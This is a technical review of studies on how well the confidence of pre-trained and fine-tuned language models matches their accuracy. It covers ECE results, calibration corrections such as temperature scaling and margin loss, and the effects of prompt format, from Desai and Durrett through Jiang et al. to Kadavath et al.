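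### Confidence during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tracked accuracy and confidence through training. They trained RoBERTa and T5, a model that generates text, to fill a blank with a label word. For sentiment, the blank was in the phrase "It was ___", and the label words included "good" and "bad".

Early in training, accuracy and confidence both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising on both right and wrong answers, so ECE grew. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave a model more trainable parameters. This pattern fits Guo and colleagues' account of overconfidence in image classifiers.

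The resulting in-domain calibration errors were several times those Desai and Durrett reported. T5 was 86.5% accurate on MNLI with an average confidence of 94.9%, giving an ECE of 8.35. RoBERTa had an ECE of 7.28 on Amazon food reviews and 17.10 on DynaSent, a deliberately difficult sentiment dataset. On DynaSent, it was 78.6% accurate and 94.6% confident.

Chen and colleagues therefore question whether pre-trained models are calibrated in-domain. They attribute Desai and Durrett's low ECEs to high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence. That explanation cannot be right for SWAG, where RoBERTa's average confidence was at most about 84%. The length of training more likely explains the difference between the two papers' results. Desai and Durrett stopped after at most three passes over the data, whereas Chen and colleagues chart MNLI training over 225,000 steps.

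Chen and colleagues also rely on the average confidence of wrong answers, which they expect to be low in a calibrated model. Under the standard definition it can be high, because a perfectly calibrated model that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer also assigns 0.9 to its wrong ones. This measure is better evidence of how poorly confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The evidence of miscalibration is the growth in ECE late in training.

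They also showed that calibration can improve on new data. RoBERTa trained on DynaSent had an ECE of 17.10 on DynaSent, but 12.48 and 9.30 on two easier sentiment datasets. T5's ECE fell on only one of the two. Out-of-domain tests usually use harder data, and that difficulty may affect calibration as much as the change of source does.

### Dropout, ensembles and other corrections

Xiao and colleagues tested four ways to correct a fine-tuned encoder's confidence. One is temperature scaling. The other three average several sets of probabilities, which lowers confidence where the sets differ. For example, if one network gives a label a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, the average is 0.75.

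- Monte Carlo dropout uses a training technique, dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. The researchers left it on during testing and averaged ten passes over each text.
- An ensemble consists of several separately fine-tuned networks, five in this case.
- Last-layer variational inference replaces the fixed parameters of the classifier on top of the encoder with probability distributions. The researchers drew parameters from these 50 times and averaged the results.

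Temperature scaling lowered ECE the most, followed by Monte Carlo dropout and then ensembles, while variational inference raised it. The corrections removed more error out-of-domain, where the initial error was larger. Temperature scaling also takes by far the least computation, since an ensemble of five requires five rounds of fine-tuning and Monte Carlo dropout requires ten passes for every prediction.

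Ensembles had worked better on networks without pre-training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ensemble members make similar mistakes when they all start from the same pre-trained parameters, so averaging has little to correct. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify questions by type (TREC), film reviews by sentiment (SST-2) and newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups), using either a tenth of the training data or all of it. The figures are ECE in points.

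| Method | TREC, 10% of data | SST-2, 10% | 20 Newsgroups, 10% | TREC, all data | SST-2, all | 20 Newsgroups, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.08 | 7.42 | 11.37 | 2.41 | 4.13 | 9.51 |
| Ensemble | 2.89 | 4.88 | 7.51 | 2.09 | 3.10 | 7.90 |
| Brier loss with entropy term | 2.48 | 5.68 | 6.62 | 1.35 | 3.21 | 6.75 |
| All of these with MixUp | 3.24 | 2.36 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 1.56 | 3.67 |

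Ensembles cut ECE by about a third when trained on a tenth of the data, but by only 13% to 25% when trained on all of it. Kim and colleagues found that the members disagreed less often when trained on all the data. Members that start alike and then fit the same examples closely end up making similar predictions.

The third row replaces cross-entropy with the Brier score and adds a term that rewards spreading probability over the labels. The last row combines this loss with an ensemble and MixUp, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. MixUp and the new loss kept the ensemble's members more varied, and the combination had by far the lowest ECE on two datasets. On TREC it did worse than the Brier loss alone, perhaps because several corrections that each lower confidence together lowered it too much on a task with little overconfidence. Kim and colleagues did not test temperature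 scaling, so their results do not show that the combination is worth the extra computation.

Xiao and colleagues also compared losses for fine-tuning BERT-base. Label smoothing, focal loss and a loss that penalises calibration error directly all gave lower ECE than cross-entropy or the Brier loss. They recommend focal loss, which multiplies each example's cross-entropy by (1 − q)³, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. (The exponent is 5 when q is below 0.2.) At q = 0.9 this factor is 0.001, so raising confidence further barely reduces the loss.

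Focal loss is not a proper loss. If option A is correct 70% of the time and B otherwise, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 56%. Focal loss therefore lowers confidence, as label smoothing does. The poor result for the Brier loss conflicts with Kim and colleagues' findings. They trained for ten passes, while Xiao and colleagues trained for at most five and stopped early, so the Brier loss may have had more overfitting to prevent in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

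Chen and colleagues preferred to train a model to predict whether an answer is right. When they used a second T5 for this, average confidence in the first T5's wrong answers on MNLI fell from 84% to 46%, but ECE rose from 8.35 to 12.24. ECE probably rose because they trained the second T5 on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it underconfident about a model that was right 86.5% of the time.

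### Low ECE with superficial cues

A classifier can also be well calibrated while relying on shortcuts, meaning words that merely tend to occur with a label. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five models on eight tasks and counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that contributed most to it were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the label. On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, every model had an ECE of about 1 point, yet 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-based.

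The definition is broad, since it counts "awesome" as a shortcut to a positive review. Bihani and Rayz also claim that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts in general, but the evidence is doubtful. On SST-2 they report ECEs of 44 to 47 points for models with F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, between about 90 and 95. Confidence in the chosen label cannot fall below 50% when there are two labels, so ECEs this high would require the models to be almost undecided on nearly every review.

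Chen and colleagues' results are more convincing evidence of this. They tested their MNLI models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that catches models relying on invalid rules of thumb. After temperature scaling, RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI was only 0.90, but on HANS the same model was 54% accurate and 82% confident. The ECE on MNLI was a fair summary of how far to trust RoBERTa on similar text, but it did not predict the 28-point gap between confidence and accuracy on text where the usual cues fail.

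### What fine-tuning changes

He et al. also measured how well RoBERTa was calibrated at predicting hidden words before any fine-tuning, which Desai and Durrett had not done. With 15% of the words hidden, as in pre-training, its ECE was 3.89 on Wikipedia text and between 2.68 and 7.52 on the texts of the six task datasets. With half the words hidden, it was between 4.30 and 10.12. So the pre-trained model was fairly well calibrated on the task it was trained on, even with unfamiliar text.

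They then fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect paraphrases in QQP. Within three passes over the data, its average confidence on Wikipedia text rose to nearly 100%, although such text has no correct label in that task. Chen and colleagues found that a RoBERTa trained on film reviews similarly classified strings of random words as positive or negative with an average confidence of 96%.

He et al. attribute this to forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites what the encoder learned in pre-training. To test this, they trained RoBERTa to keep predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text during fine-tuning, with the original model's predictions as targets. ECE fell from 10.09 to 1.27 on TwitterPPDB and from 8.80 to 5.23 on HellaSWAG. Accuracy changed little on TwitterPPDB and rose slightly on HellaSWAG.

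Other ways of preserving the encoder had mixed effects. LoRA, which freezes the pre-trained parameters and trains a small addition to them, halved the ECE on HellaSWAG but raised it on SWAG from 1.38 to 5.12. Good calibration does not require pre-training on word prediction, since ELECTRA did best in Xiao and colleagues' tests after learning only to detect replaced words.

Chen and colleagues compared pre-trained models with the same architectures trained from random parameters, a comparison missing from Desai and Durrett's study. Pre-training lowered ECE on SST-2 and AG News but made almost no difference on MNLI and on a set of questions from Yahoo. Its benefit to calibration therefore depends on the task, and long fine-tuning can outweigh it. None of these models had instruction or preference training, so overconfidence in an aligned model does not by itself show that alignment caused it.

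## Jiang et al. (2021): question answering with T5, BART and GPT-2

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the probability a text generator gives to the words of an answer matches how often such answers are right. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Their main model, UnifiedQA, answered 76.9% of an ordinary multiple-choice test correctly with an ECE of 9.5, and 43.7% of a harder one with an ECE of 22.2. A combination of corrections reduced the ECE on the first test to 4.4. But UnifiedQA had already been trained on question answering, and the models without that training scored little better than guessing. The study is therefore less informative about base models than its conclusion suggests.

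### From a label to the text of an answer

Desai and Durrett's classifiers have one output per label, whereas a generator has probabilities only for the next token. Jiang and colleagues therefore scored each candidate answer Y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, by its probability given the question X:

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

They then divided by the total for all the candidates:

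confidence in Y = P(Y | X) / Σ P(Y′ | X),

where the sum runs over every candidate Y′, including Y. The candidate with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the input contains the question, the options marked (A), (B) and so on, and a passage if the question comes with one. The model scores the words of each option, such as "photosynthesis". Later studies of base models mostly scored the option's letter instead.

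Normalising does not remove the disadvantage of long answers. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, a two-token option gets 0.25 and a four-token option gets 0.0625. After normalising, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.2, even though nothing in the question favours the shorter option. The correct answers in these datasets average about four to seven tokens, so small differences per token can multiply into near-certainty. Jiang and colleagues did not correct for length.

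Extractive questions, where the answer is a stretch of words from a passage, do not come with a list of candidate answers. Scoring every possible stretch would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues first found the ten tokens in the passage that the model rated most probable as the start of an answer. They then scored the stretches beginning with those tokens, up to a maximum length such as 20 tokens, and kept the five most probable as candidates.

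This list has two weaknesses. Its answers can overlap, as in one question about civil disobedience where the candidates included "public official", "public officials", "head of government" and "head of government of a country". The right answer may also be missing, yet the five confidences still add up to 1. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the right answer was missing.

### An ECE over every candidate

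Jiang and colleagues binned all the candidate answers, not only the one the model chose, which makes their calibration errors look smaller than those in the classifier studies. The metric in *Full-ECE* (2024) extends the same idea to every token in the vocabulary.

A model that answers four-option questions with total certainty and is right 77% of the time would have a standard ECE of 23 points. If ECE is computed over all candidates instead, the chosen options make up a quarter of the total and have a gap of 23 points. The other three quarters have zero confidence but are correct 7.7% of the time. The ECE is then 0.25 × 23 + 0.75 × 7.7, or 11.5 points, half the standard figure.

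UnifiedQA was about as accurate as this imaginary model, and its ECE of 9.5 is not far below 11.5. If its overconfidence lay in the answers it chose, as the reliability diagram suggests, its standard ECE would have been about 18 or 19. By the same reasoning, its ECE of 22.2 on the harder test would have been about 44. These are estimates, but they show that 9.5 is not directly comparable with the 2 or 3 points that Desai and Durrett found for BERT and RoBERTa in-domain, and that the real difference was much larger than these figures suggest.

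### The models before correction

T5 generates text with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Jiang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version for most experiments and the 11-billion-parameter version for comparison. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) introduced UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on eight question-answering datasets in four formats. It is therefore a task-fine-tuned model, although its task is broader than those of the classifiers.

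Jiang and colleagues also tested BART, another encoder-decoder model, which has 0.4 billion parameters, and GPT-2 large, a conventional language model with 0.7 billion. They tested each model as released and after fine-tuning it the same way as UnifiedQA.

The main test averages results over several datasets, including science exam questions, reading comprehension and questions about social situations. The harder test is MMLU. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points.

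| Model | Main test | MMLU | Extractive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion | 31.3 / 23.1 | 26.8 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 16.6 |
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | 76.9 / 9.5 | 43.7 / 22.2 | 40.1 / 11.4 |
| T5, 11 billion | 35.9 / 20.6 | 27.4 / 23.5 | – |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 81.6 / 6.7 | 47.9 / 17.5 | – |
| BART | 29.5 / 22.5 | – | – |
| BART, fine-tuned | 66.2 / 16.6 | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | 27.2 / 24.4 | – | – |
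| GPT-2 large, fine-tuned | 41.4 / 24.3 | – | – |

Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU and slightly more on the main test, where some questions have only three options. The four models without question-answering training score close to that.

UnifiedQA's confidences were mostly near 0 or 1. When asked what process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00.

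Part of the gap between 9.5 and 22.2 is probably due to UnifiedQA's familiarity with the main test's sources. Its training sets included RACE, MCTest and ARC, which all contribute questions to the main test, while MMLU was both new to it and harder. Like Desai and Durrett's classifiers, UnifiedQA was better calibrated on data similar to its training data.

### Training on the candidates

Jiang and colleagues tried two losses that, unlike the ordinary fine-tuning loss, compare the correct answer with the other candidates. Both use the score s(Y) = log P(Y | X) for each candidate Y.

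The softmax loss is

−log [exp(s(Y)) / Σ exp(s(Y′))],

where Y is the correct answer. The expression in brackets is the normalised confidence defined above, so this is cross-entropy applied to the very number whose calibration they measured. It is a proper loss for that number.

The margin loss is

Σ max(0, τ + s(Y′) − s(Y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong candidates. Once the correct answer's score exceeds a wrong candidate's by τ, that candidate adds nothing to the loss, and the model gains nothing from further confidence.

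The margin loss is not proper. With two candidates, the expected loss is lowest when the one more likely to be correct leads by exactly τ, whether it is correct 60% or 90% of the time. With τ = 2, the model would give that candidate a confidence of 0.88 in both cases. Even so, the margin loss had a lower ECE than the softmax loss on both multiple-choice tests, with 5.7 against 6.5 on the main test and 14.4 against 16.1 on MMLU. Capping confidence helps a model that is overconfident on nearly every question, even if the cap is too high or too low for many of them.

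Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement in calibration to the form of the loss functions. But the extra training also used new questions from seven multiple-choice datasets, and they do not report results for ordinary training on those questions. Accuracy hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the new data explain the improvement.

### Corrections after training

The remaining methods leave the model's parameters alone. For multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues applied them to the margin-trained model.

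- **Temperature scaling** used the logarithms of the candidates' probabilities as logits, with T fitted on held-out questions from the seven training datasets.
- **Boosted decision trees** are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. They predicted whether a candidate was right from its confidence, the entropy of the candidates' confidences (how evenly the model spreads them), the perplexity of the input (how improbable the model finds the question's text) and the lengths of the input and output.
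- **Paraphrasing** adds up the probabilities of several wordings of each candidate. A translation system turned each candidate into German and back in up to 100 ways, and the five most frequent wordings counted.
- **Retrieval** finds the most relevant Wikipedia article and appends its first three sentences to the question.

| UnifiedQA, 3 billion | Main test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.9 / 9.5 | 43.7 / 22.2 |
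| Softmax loss | 76.7 / 6.5 | 43.3 / 16.1 |
| Margin loss | 76.9 / 5.7 | 43.1 / 14.4 |
| Margin loss, temperature scaling | 76.9 / 4.9 | 43.1 / 7.5 |
| Margin loss, decision trees | 77.1 / 5.5 | 43.1 / 8.8 |
| Margin loss, paraphrasing | 76.7 / 5.1 | 42.9 / 12.2 |
| Margin loss, retrieval | 74.4 / 5.1 | 43.2 / 13.0 |
| Margin loss, temperature, paraphrasing and retrieval | 74.8 / 4.4 | 43.1 / 7.9 |

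The combination in the last row gives the study's main result, a fall from 9.5 to 4.4. Most of that fall comes from the margin loss and temperature scaling, which together reach 4.9. Paraphrasing and retrieval remove another half a point but lower accuracy by two points, with retrieval causing nearly all of the accuracy loss. On MMLU, the full combination is slightly worse than temperature scaling alone. Someone who wants usable confidence estimates from this model would do well to stop at temperature scaling.

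It is also unclear how much of the improvement in calibration required retraining. For multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues do not report ECE for UnifiedQA with temperature scaling but without the margin loss. On MMLU, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, halved the calibration error that remained after training with the margin loss, so it might have removed much of the error on its own.

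The decision trees used more information than temperature scaling but did worse on both tests. They were trained on different datasets from the ones used for testing, and the relation between a feature such as question length and correctness may vary between datasets.

On extractive questions, even the best method, decision trees, cut UnifiedQA's ECE only from 11.4 to 10.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the spans from their search are harder to calibrate than hand-written options, citing the average entropy of the confidences, which was 0.40 for extractive questions and 0.13 for multiple-choice ones. A more specific difficulty is that all five spans may be wrong, in which case every confidence should be zero, which no temperature can produce.

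### How much the wording matters

To show why paraphrasing might help, Jiang and colleagues give a question about Addison, who had practised for a driving test for months and finally felt ready. The options are "excited", "careless" and "devoted", and the right one is "devoted". The model gave "devoted" a probability of only 0.04, but gave 0.94 to "dedicated", which means nearly the same.

They call these figures probabilities and list two more, 0.11 for "commitment" and 0.39 for "dedication". The four add up to 1.48, so they cannot be the raw probabilities of four different answers to one input. A text can begin with at most one of these words, so their probabilities can sum to at most 1. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, prove that this limit holds for any set of strings in which none is the beginning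 of another.

Each figure may be a normalised confidence, computed by replacing "devoted" with that wording and keeping the other two options. If so, the example still shows that rewording an option can reverse a model's apparent opinion, but it doesn't show how the model divides its probability among the four words.

Paraphrasing modestly improved UnifiedQA's calibration, lowering its ECE from 5.7 to 5.1 on the main test and from 14.4 to 12.2 on MMLU. Using more paraphrases helped, but there was little gain beyond ten. Candidate answers whose confidence improved came from shorter questions, with an average length of 187, compared with 320 for those whose confidence stayed the same.

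A modest effect is unsurprising for a model that has learned to copy its answer from the list. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that UnifiedQA, given OpenbookQA questions, wrote one of the listed options 99.4% of the time, which leaves little probability for other wordings.

The problem can be severe for base models, which have had no such training. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied it in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Puddle", another option, can then receive more probability than "whirlpool bath" even if the model gives far more probability to baths than to puddles.

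Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", without the question. An option therefore scores highly if the question makes it much more likely. On OpenbookQA, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSWAG, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probability per token raised it to 77.2%. A model's measured accuracy can thus depend heavily on how its answers are scored. The new scores help to choose an answer, but they are not confidences, because they are ratios that can exceed 1.

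Wiegreffe and colleagues then calculated the most probability that other wordings could have received by subtracting the total probability of the listed options from 1. If the best option has 0.55 and the next has 0.35, at most 0.10 went to synonyms. Even if all of it went to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45, and the model's choice would not change.

They tested three base models and three with instruction training. On MMLU, listing the options in the prompt raised their combined probability from about zero to 67% on average, even when the prompt left out the question. Including the question added only 3 more points, though it raised accuracy by 12. But a higher combined probability did not always improve accuracy. Two of the base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt did not list the options. Competition between wordings is therefore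 only part of the problem, and a prompt that works well for UnifiedQA may lower a base model's accuracy.

### Larger models

UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters had an ECE of 6.7 on the main test and 17.5 on MMLU, compared with 9.5 and 22.2 for the smaller version. Jiang and colleagues contrast this result with Guo and colleagues' finding that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated. They suggest that language models have so much training text that a larger model can model it better instead of overfitting.

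Some of the improvement follows from accuracy alone, since a model that is nearly always certain has lower calibration error if it makes fewer mistakes. On the main test, the larger model made 20% fewer errors and had 29% lower ECE. On MMLU, it made only 7% fewer errors but had 21% lower ECE, so accuracy does not fully explain the improvement, at least on MMLU. The comparison covers only two sizes of one fine-tuned model, which is weak evidence that larger models are generally better calibrated.

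The corrections lowered the larger model's ECE on the main test from 6.7 to 3.2. Again, the margin loss accounted for nearly all of the reduction, lowering the ECE to 3.4 on its own. The decision trees raised it back to 6.5. On MMLU, the full combination had the lowest ECE, at 8.5.

BART and GPT-2 responded in the same way after fine-tuning. With the margin loss and temperature scaling, BART's ECE fell from 16.6 to 6.4 and GPT-2's from 24.3 to 6.7. GPT-2 was better calibrated but still answered only 45% of the questions correctly.

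### A temperature that did not transfer

After the full combination, UnifiedQA was slightly underconfident on the main test. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the temperature was the cause, because they had fitted it on other datasets. When they refitted it on the test data, which is not possible in practice, the best value fell from 1.35 to 1.13 and the reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal.

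The difference is small for any one answer. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.95, a temperature of 1.13 reduces this to 0.93 and a temperature of 1.35 reduces it to 0.90.

This temperature was too high for the new data, whereas Desai and Durrett's were too low. The reason may be that UnifiedQA's original training had covered several of the datasets in the main test but not QASC, Winogrande, CommonsenseQA or PIQA, which were among those used to fit the temperature. Before any correction, its ECE was 13.3 on the fitting datasets and 9.5 on the test datasets, although the number of options per question also differs between them. *Thermometer* (2024) describes a later method for calibrating a language model across tasks, which trains an auxiliary model on data from several of them.

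### How far the "emphatic no" reaches

The best evidence for the claim comes from UnifiedQA, which was badly overconfident even on familiar kinds of question. But it had been fine-tuned on thousands of labelled questions, and Chen and colleagues later found that long fine-tuning makes T5 more confident without making it more accurate. The result therefore cannot show whether the model was already overconfident before fine-tuning.

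Raw T5's ECE was even higher, but this doesn't settle the question, because T5 is an odd choice for a test of base models. Its pre-training replaces short stretches of text with markers and trains the model to write out the missing words between matching markers. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, point out that a T5 trained only in this way has never read or written ordinary text without markers. They kept such models frozen and trained only a prompt for each task. On many tasks, the middle-sized models never learned to produce a valid label and scored zero.

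*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, reports that its pre-training mixed labelled tasks with filling gaps in text. *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020) lists translation, summarisation, classification and question answering among those tasks. The raw T5 that Jiang and colleagues used was therefore not a base model in the strict sense either. The labelled tasks did not help it much here, perhaps because they came with a prefix that named the task, while the UnifiedQA format has none.

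GPT-2 large is the only true base model in the study, and its ECE of 24.4 is the highest on the main test. This shows that a base model's probabilities for answer text can be badly calibrated. But GPT-2 answered only 27.2% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Its prompt included no worked examples, and the scoring rule favours short answers and common words.

GPT-2's low accuracy makes its ECE less informative. The model could still have been calibrated by giving each of four options a probability of about 0.25. A very high temperature would have had roughly this effect, removing nearly all of the calibration error without making the answers more useful. The high ECE mostly shows that differences in length and wording produced large differences in probability where the model had no knowledge to support them.

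The study did not include a base model that could do the task. Kadavath and colleagues later tested much larger base models on questions with lettered options and found good calibration, which improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Their result shows that poor calibration is not true of all models trained to predict text. It does not refute the measurements on T5 and GPT-2, because they used different models, a different prompt and a different probability.

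## Base models answering multiple-choice questions: GPT-3 to Kadavath et al. (2022)

In 2020, GPT-3's confidence on exam questions was a poor guide to its accuracy. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues tested smaller base models on the same questions and found the largest of them well calibrated. Both studies listed the options under letters in the prompt and used the probability the model assigned to each letter as its confidence, so lettered options alone cannot explain the difference in calibration. The studies differed in how the models were trained and how calibration was measured.

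### GPT-3 on MMLU

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They tested GPT-3 in four sizes. Each prompt named the subject, gave up to five solved questions, and then presented a new question with options marked (A) to (D), followed by the word "Answer:". They took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer.

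The three smaller GPT-3 models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues compared average confidence with accuracy in each subject for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| Largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any subject (points) | 24 | 14 |
| Correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

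They concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated, and only somewhat better calibrated when the prompt included examples. In one mistake, the few-shot model assigned 97.5% probability to the answer that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes. The correct number is 46, in 23 pairs.

These figures are not comparable with an ECE, because each is the largest gap among 57 subjects, whereas ECE is an average. Some of each gap is also noise. MMLU's smallest subjects have 100 questions, and with that few, even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would typically differ from its average confidence by about 4 points. The largest of 57 such differences could be around 10. The few-shot gap of 14 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but the zero-shot gap of 24 is too large to explain by chance.

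Averaging over a subject can also hide errors, as a single wide bin does, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Hendrycks and colleagues give one figure based on individual questions, a root-mean-square calibration error of 19.4 points for zero-shot elementary mathematics. This measure gives more weight to larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. The figure supports their conclusion, but it comes from a subject in which GPT-3 was close to guessing, with 29.9% accuracy.

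### Why letters did not help GPT-3 much

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the answer is useful only if the model connects that letter to the option it labels. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this ability symbol binding and found it weak in GPT-3. In one example with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, GPT-3 chose A when A was pizza, and still chose A after they swapped pizza and French beans.

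They measured the ability by putting each question's options in every possible order and recording how often the model chose its most frequent answer. A model that always picks the letter A would score 25% on four-option questions, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. GPT-2 scored close to 25%. GPT-3 scored higher, especially with worked examples, but only about half as high as Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on computer code.

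The difference also affected accuracy. The next table shows percentage accuracy with five worked examples. "Text" means scoring the words of each option with the best of three methods, and "letters" means listing the options and scoring their letters.

| Test | GPT-3, text | GPT-3, letters | Codex, text | Codex, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
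| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

Answering with letters lowered GPT-3's accuracy on all three tests and raised that of Codex. An aligned version of GPT-3 also did much better with letters, but alignment is not necessary for this improvement, since Codex improved without it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches symbol binding because programs constantly use names and indices to refer to other things.

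They did not measure calibration, but weak symbol binding would probably harm it. If a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.6 on every question, and A is correct on a quarter of them, the model is overconfident by 35 percentage points. This may explain part of GPT-3's miscalibration on MMLU.

GPT-3 was sensitive to other features of the prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that the choice of worked examples, and even their order, could move its accuracy from near chance to near the best known results. The model favoured answers that appeared near the end of the prompt or were common in its training text. They corrected for this by replacing the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and adjusting the probabilities until every answer to it was equally likely. They call this calibration, although it removes a preference for certain answers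 rather than directly matching confidence to accuracy.

### Gopher and BIG-bench

The first favourable report came from DeepMind. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, on MMLU with five worked examples. They listed the options under letters and compared the probabilities Gopher gave to "(A)", "(B)" and so on. Gopher answered 60.0% correctly, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.

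Rae and colleagues describe Gopher as well calibrated on MMLU, but their evidence is a single chart with one point per subject, and they report no calibration error. As in the GPT-3 comparison, errors that cancel within a subject would not show up. The result is best taken as a sign that a more capable base model could be better calibrated than GPT-3 in nearly the same format. Kadavath and colleagues write that this result led them to try various multiple-choice formats.

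BIG-bench, the other large test of the period, gave less favourable results. Its 450 authors assembled 204 tasks in areas such as linguistics, mathematics and common sense, and ran them on models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of them, reports that calibration improved with model size but remained poor in absolute terms.

Kadavath and colleagues then used the multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench and found good calibration. They tested different models, but they also labeled the options with letters. BIG-bench's default format puts the word "choice:" before each option, and the model has to write out the whole answer. When Kadavath and colleagues gave their own models the default format, calibration was worse than with letters. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from the prompt format.

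### Kadavath and colleagues' test

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. They had trained each on 850 billion tokens, about 10% of which were code. The largest model had less than a third of GPT-3's parameters but almost three times as much training text, since GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Besides BIG-bench and MMLU, they used three harder tests: TruthfulQA, whose questions elicit common misconceptions; QuALITY, which has questions about long texts; and LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning. Their prompts have the following form, shown with an invented question.

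```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Choices:
 (A) Venus
 (B) Mercury
 (C) Mars
Answer:
```

The probability of "(B)" is the model's confidence in Mercury. In the few-shot version, solved questions in the same form come first.

Every option in this format is a single token, so it avoids the bias against long options and the competition between wordings that affected Jiang and colleagues' scores for answer text. Holtzman and colleagues give an example of this competition. GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it preferred "Canada" when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.". With letters, the model can put its probability for all the names of the United States on "(A)".

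Kadavath and colleagues expect it to be crucial that the options appear in the prompt, because otherwise a model could correctly answer either "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president." Their comparison with the default BIG-bench format shows that answering with letters helps even when the options are already in the prompt. It does not test their expectation, because both formats show the options and differ mainly in whether the model answers with a letter or the full text.

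### Results by size and task

In the lettered format, the 52-billion-parameter model's calibration curve ran close to the diagonal on BIG-bench as a whole. Large models were also well calibrated on MMLU and the three harder tests. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues plot the multiple-choice ECEs without printing their values, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their magnitude.

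Kadavath et al. compute ECE from only the model's top answer, so a lenient measure does not explain their good results. Jiang et al. used the more lenient method of scoring every candidate and still found large errors. The calibration curves in Kadavath et al. include every option, so a curve near the diagonal is weaker evidence of good calibration than a low ECE.

Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-bench tasks, which suggests that higher accuracy alone does not explain the larger models' better calibration. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On this scale, 62.5% on a four-option task counts as 0.5. The LogiQA results are consistent with this finding, since the task was difficult for the models but the large ones were still well calibrated on it.

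Calibration was good on BIG-bench as a whole, but an appendix shows that it was fairly poor on several tasks with many questions. Pooling the tasks can hide such cases, so a user with a particular task in mind would need to test the model on that task.

Kadavath and colleagues write that predictions in the work of Desai and Durrett and of Jiang and colleagues typically had to be adjusted to achieve good calibration. In contrast, their own base models needed no adjustment, although an RLHF version did. The comparison is fair to Jiang and colleagues, who relied on further training and temperature scaling, but less fair to Desai and Durrett, whose classifiers had in-domain ECEs below 3 points without correction and needed adjustment mainly on data from other sources.

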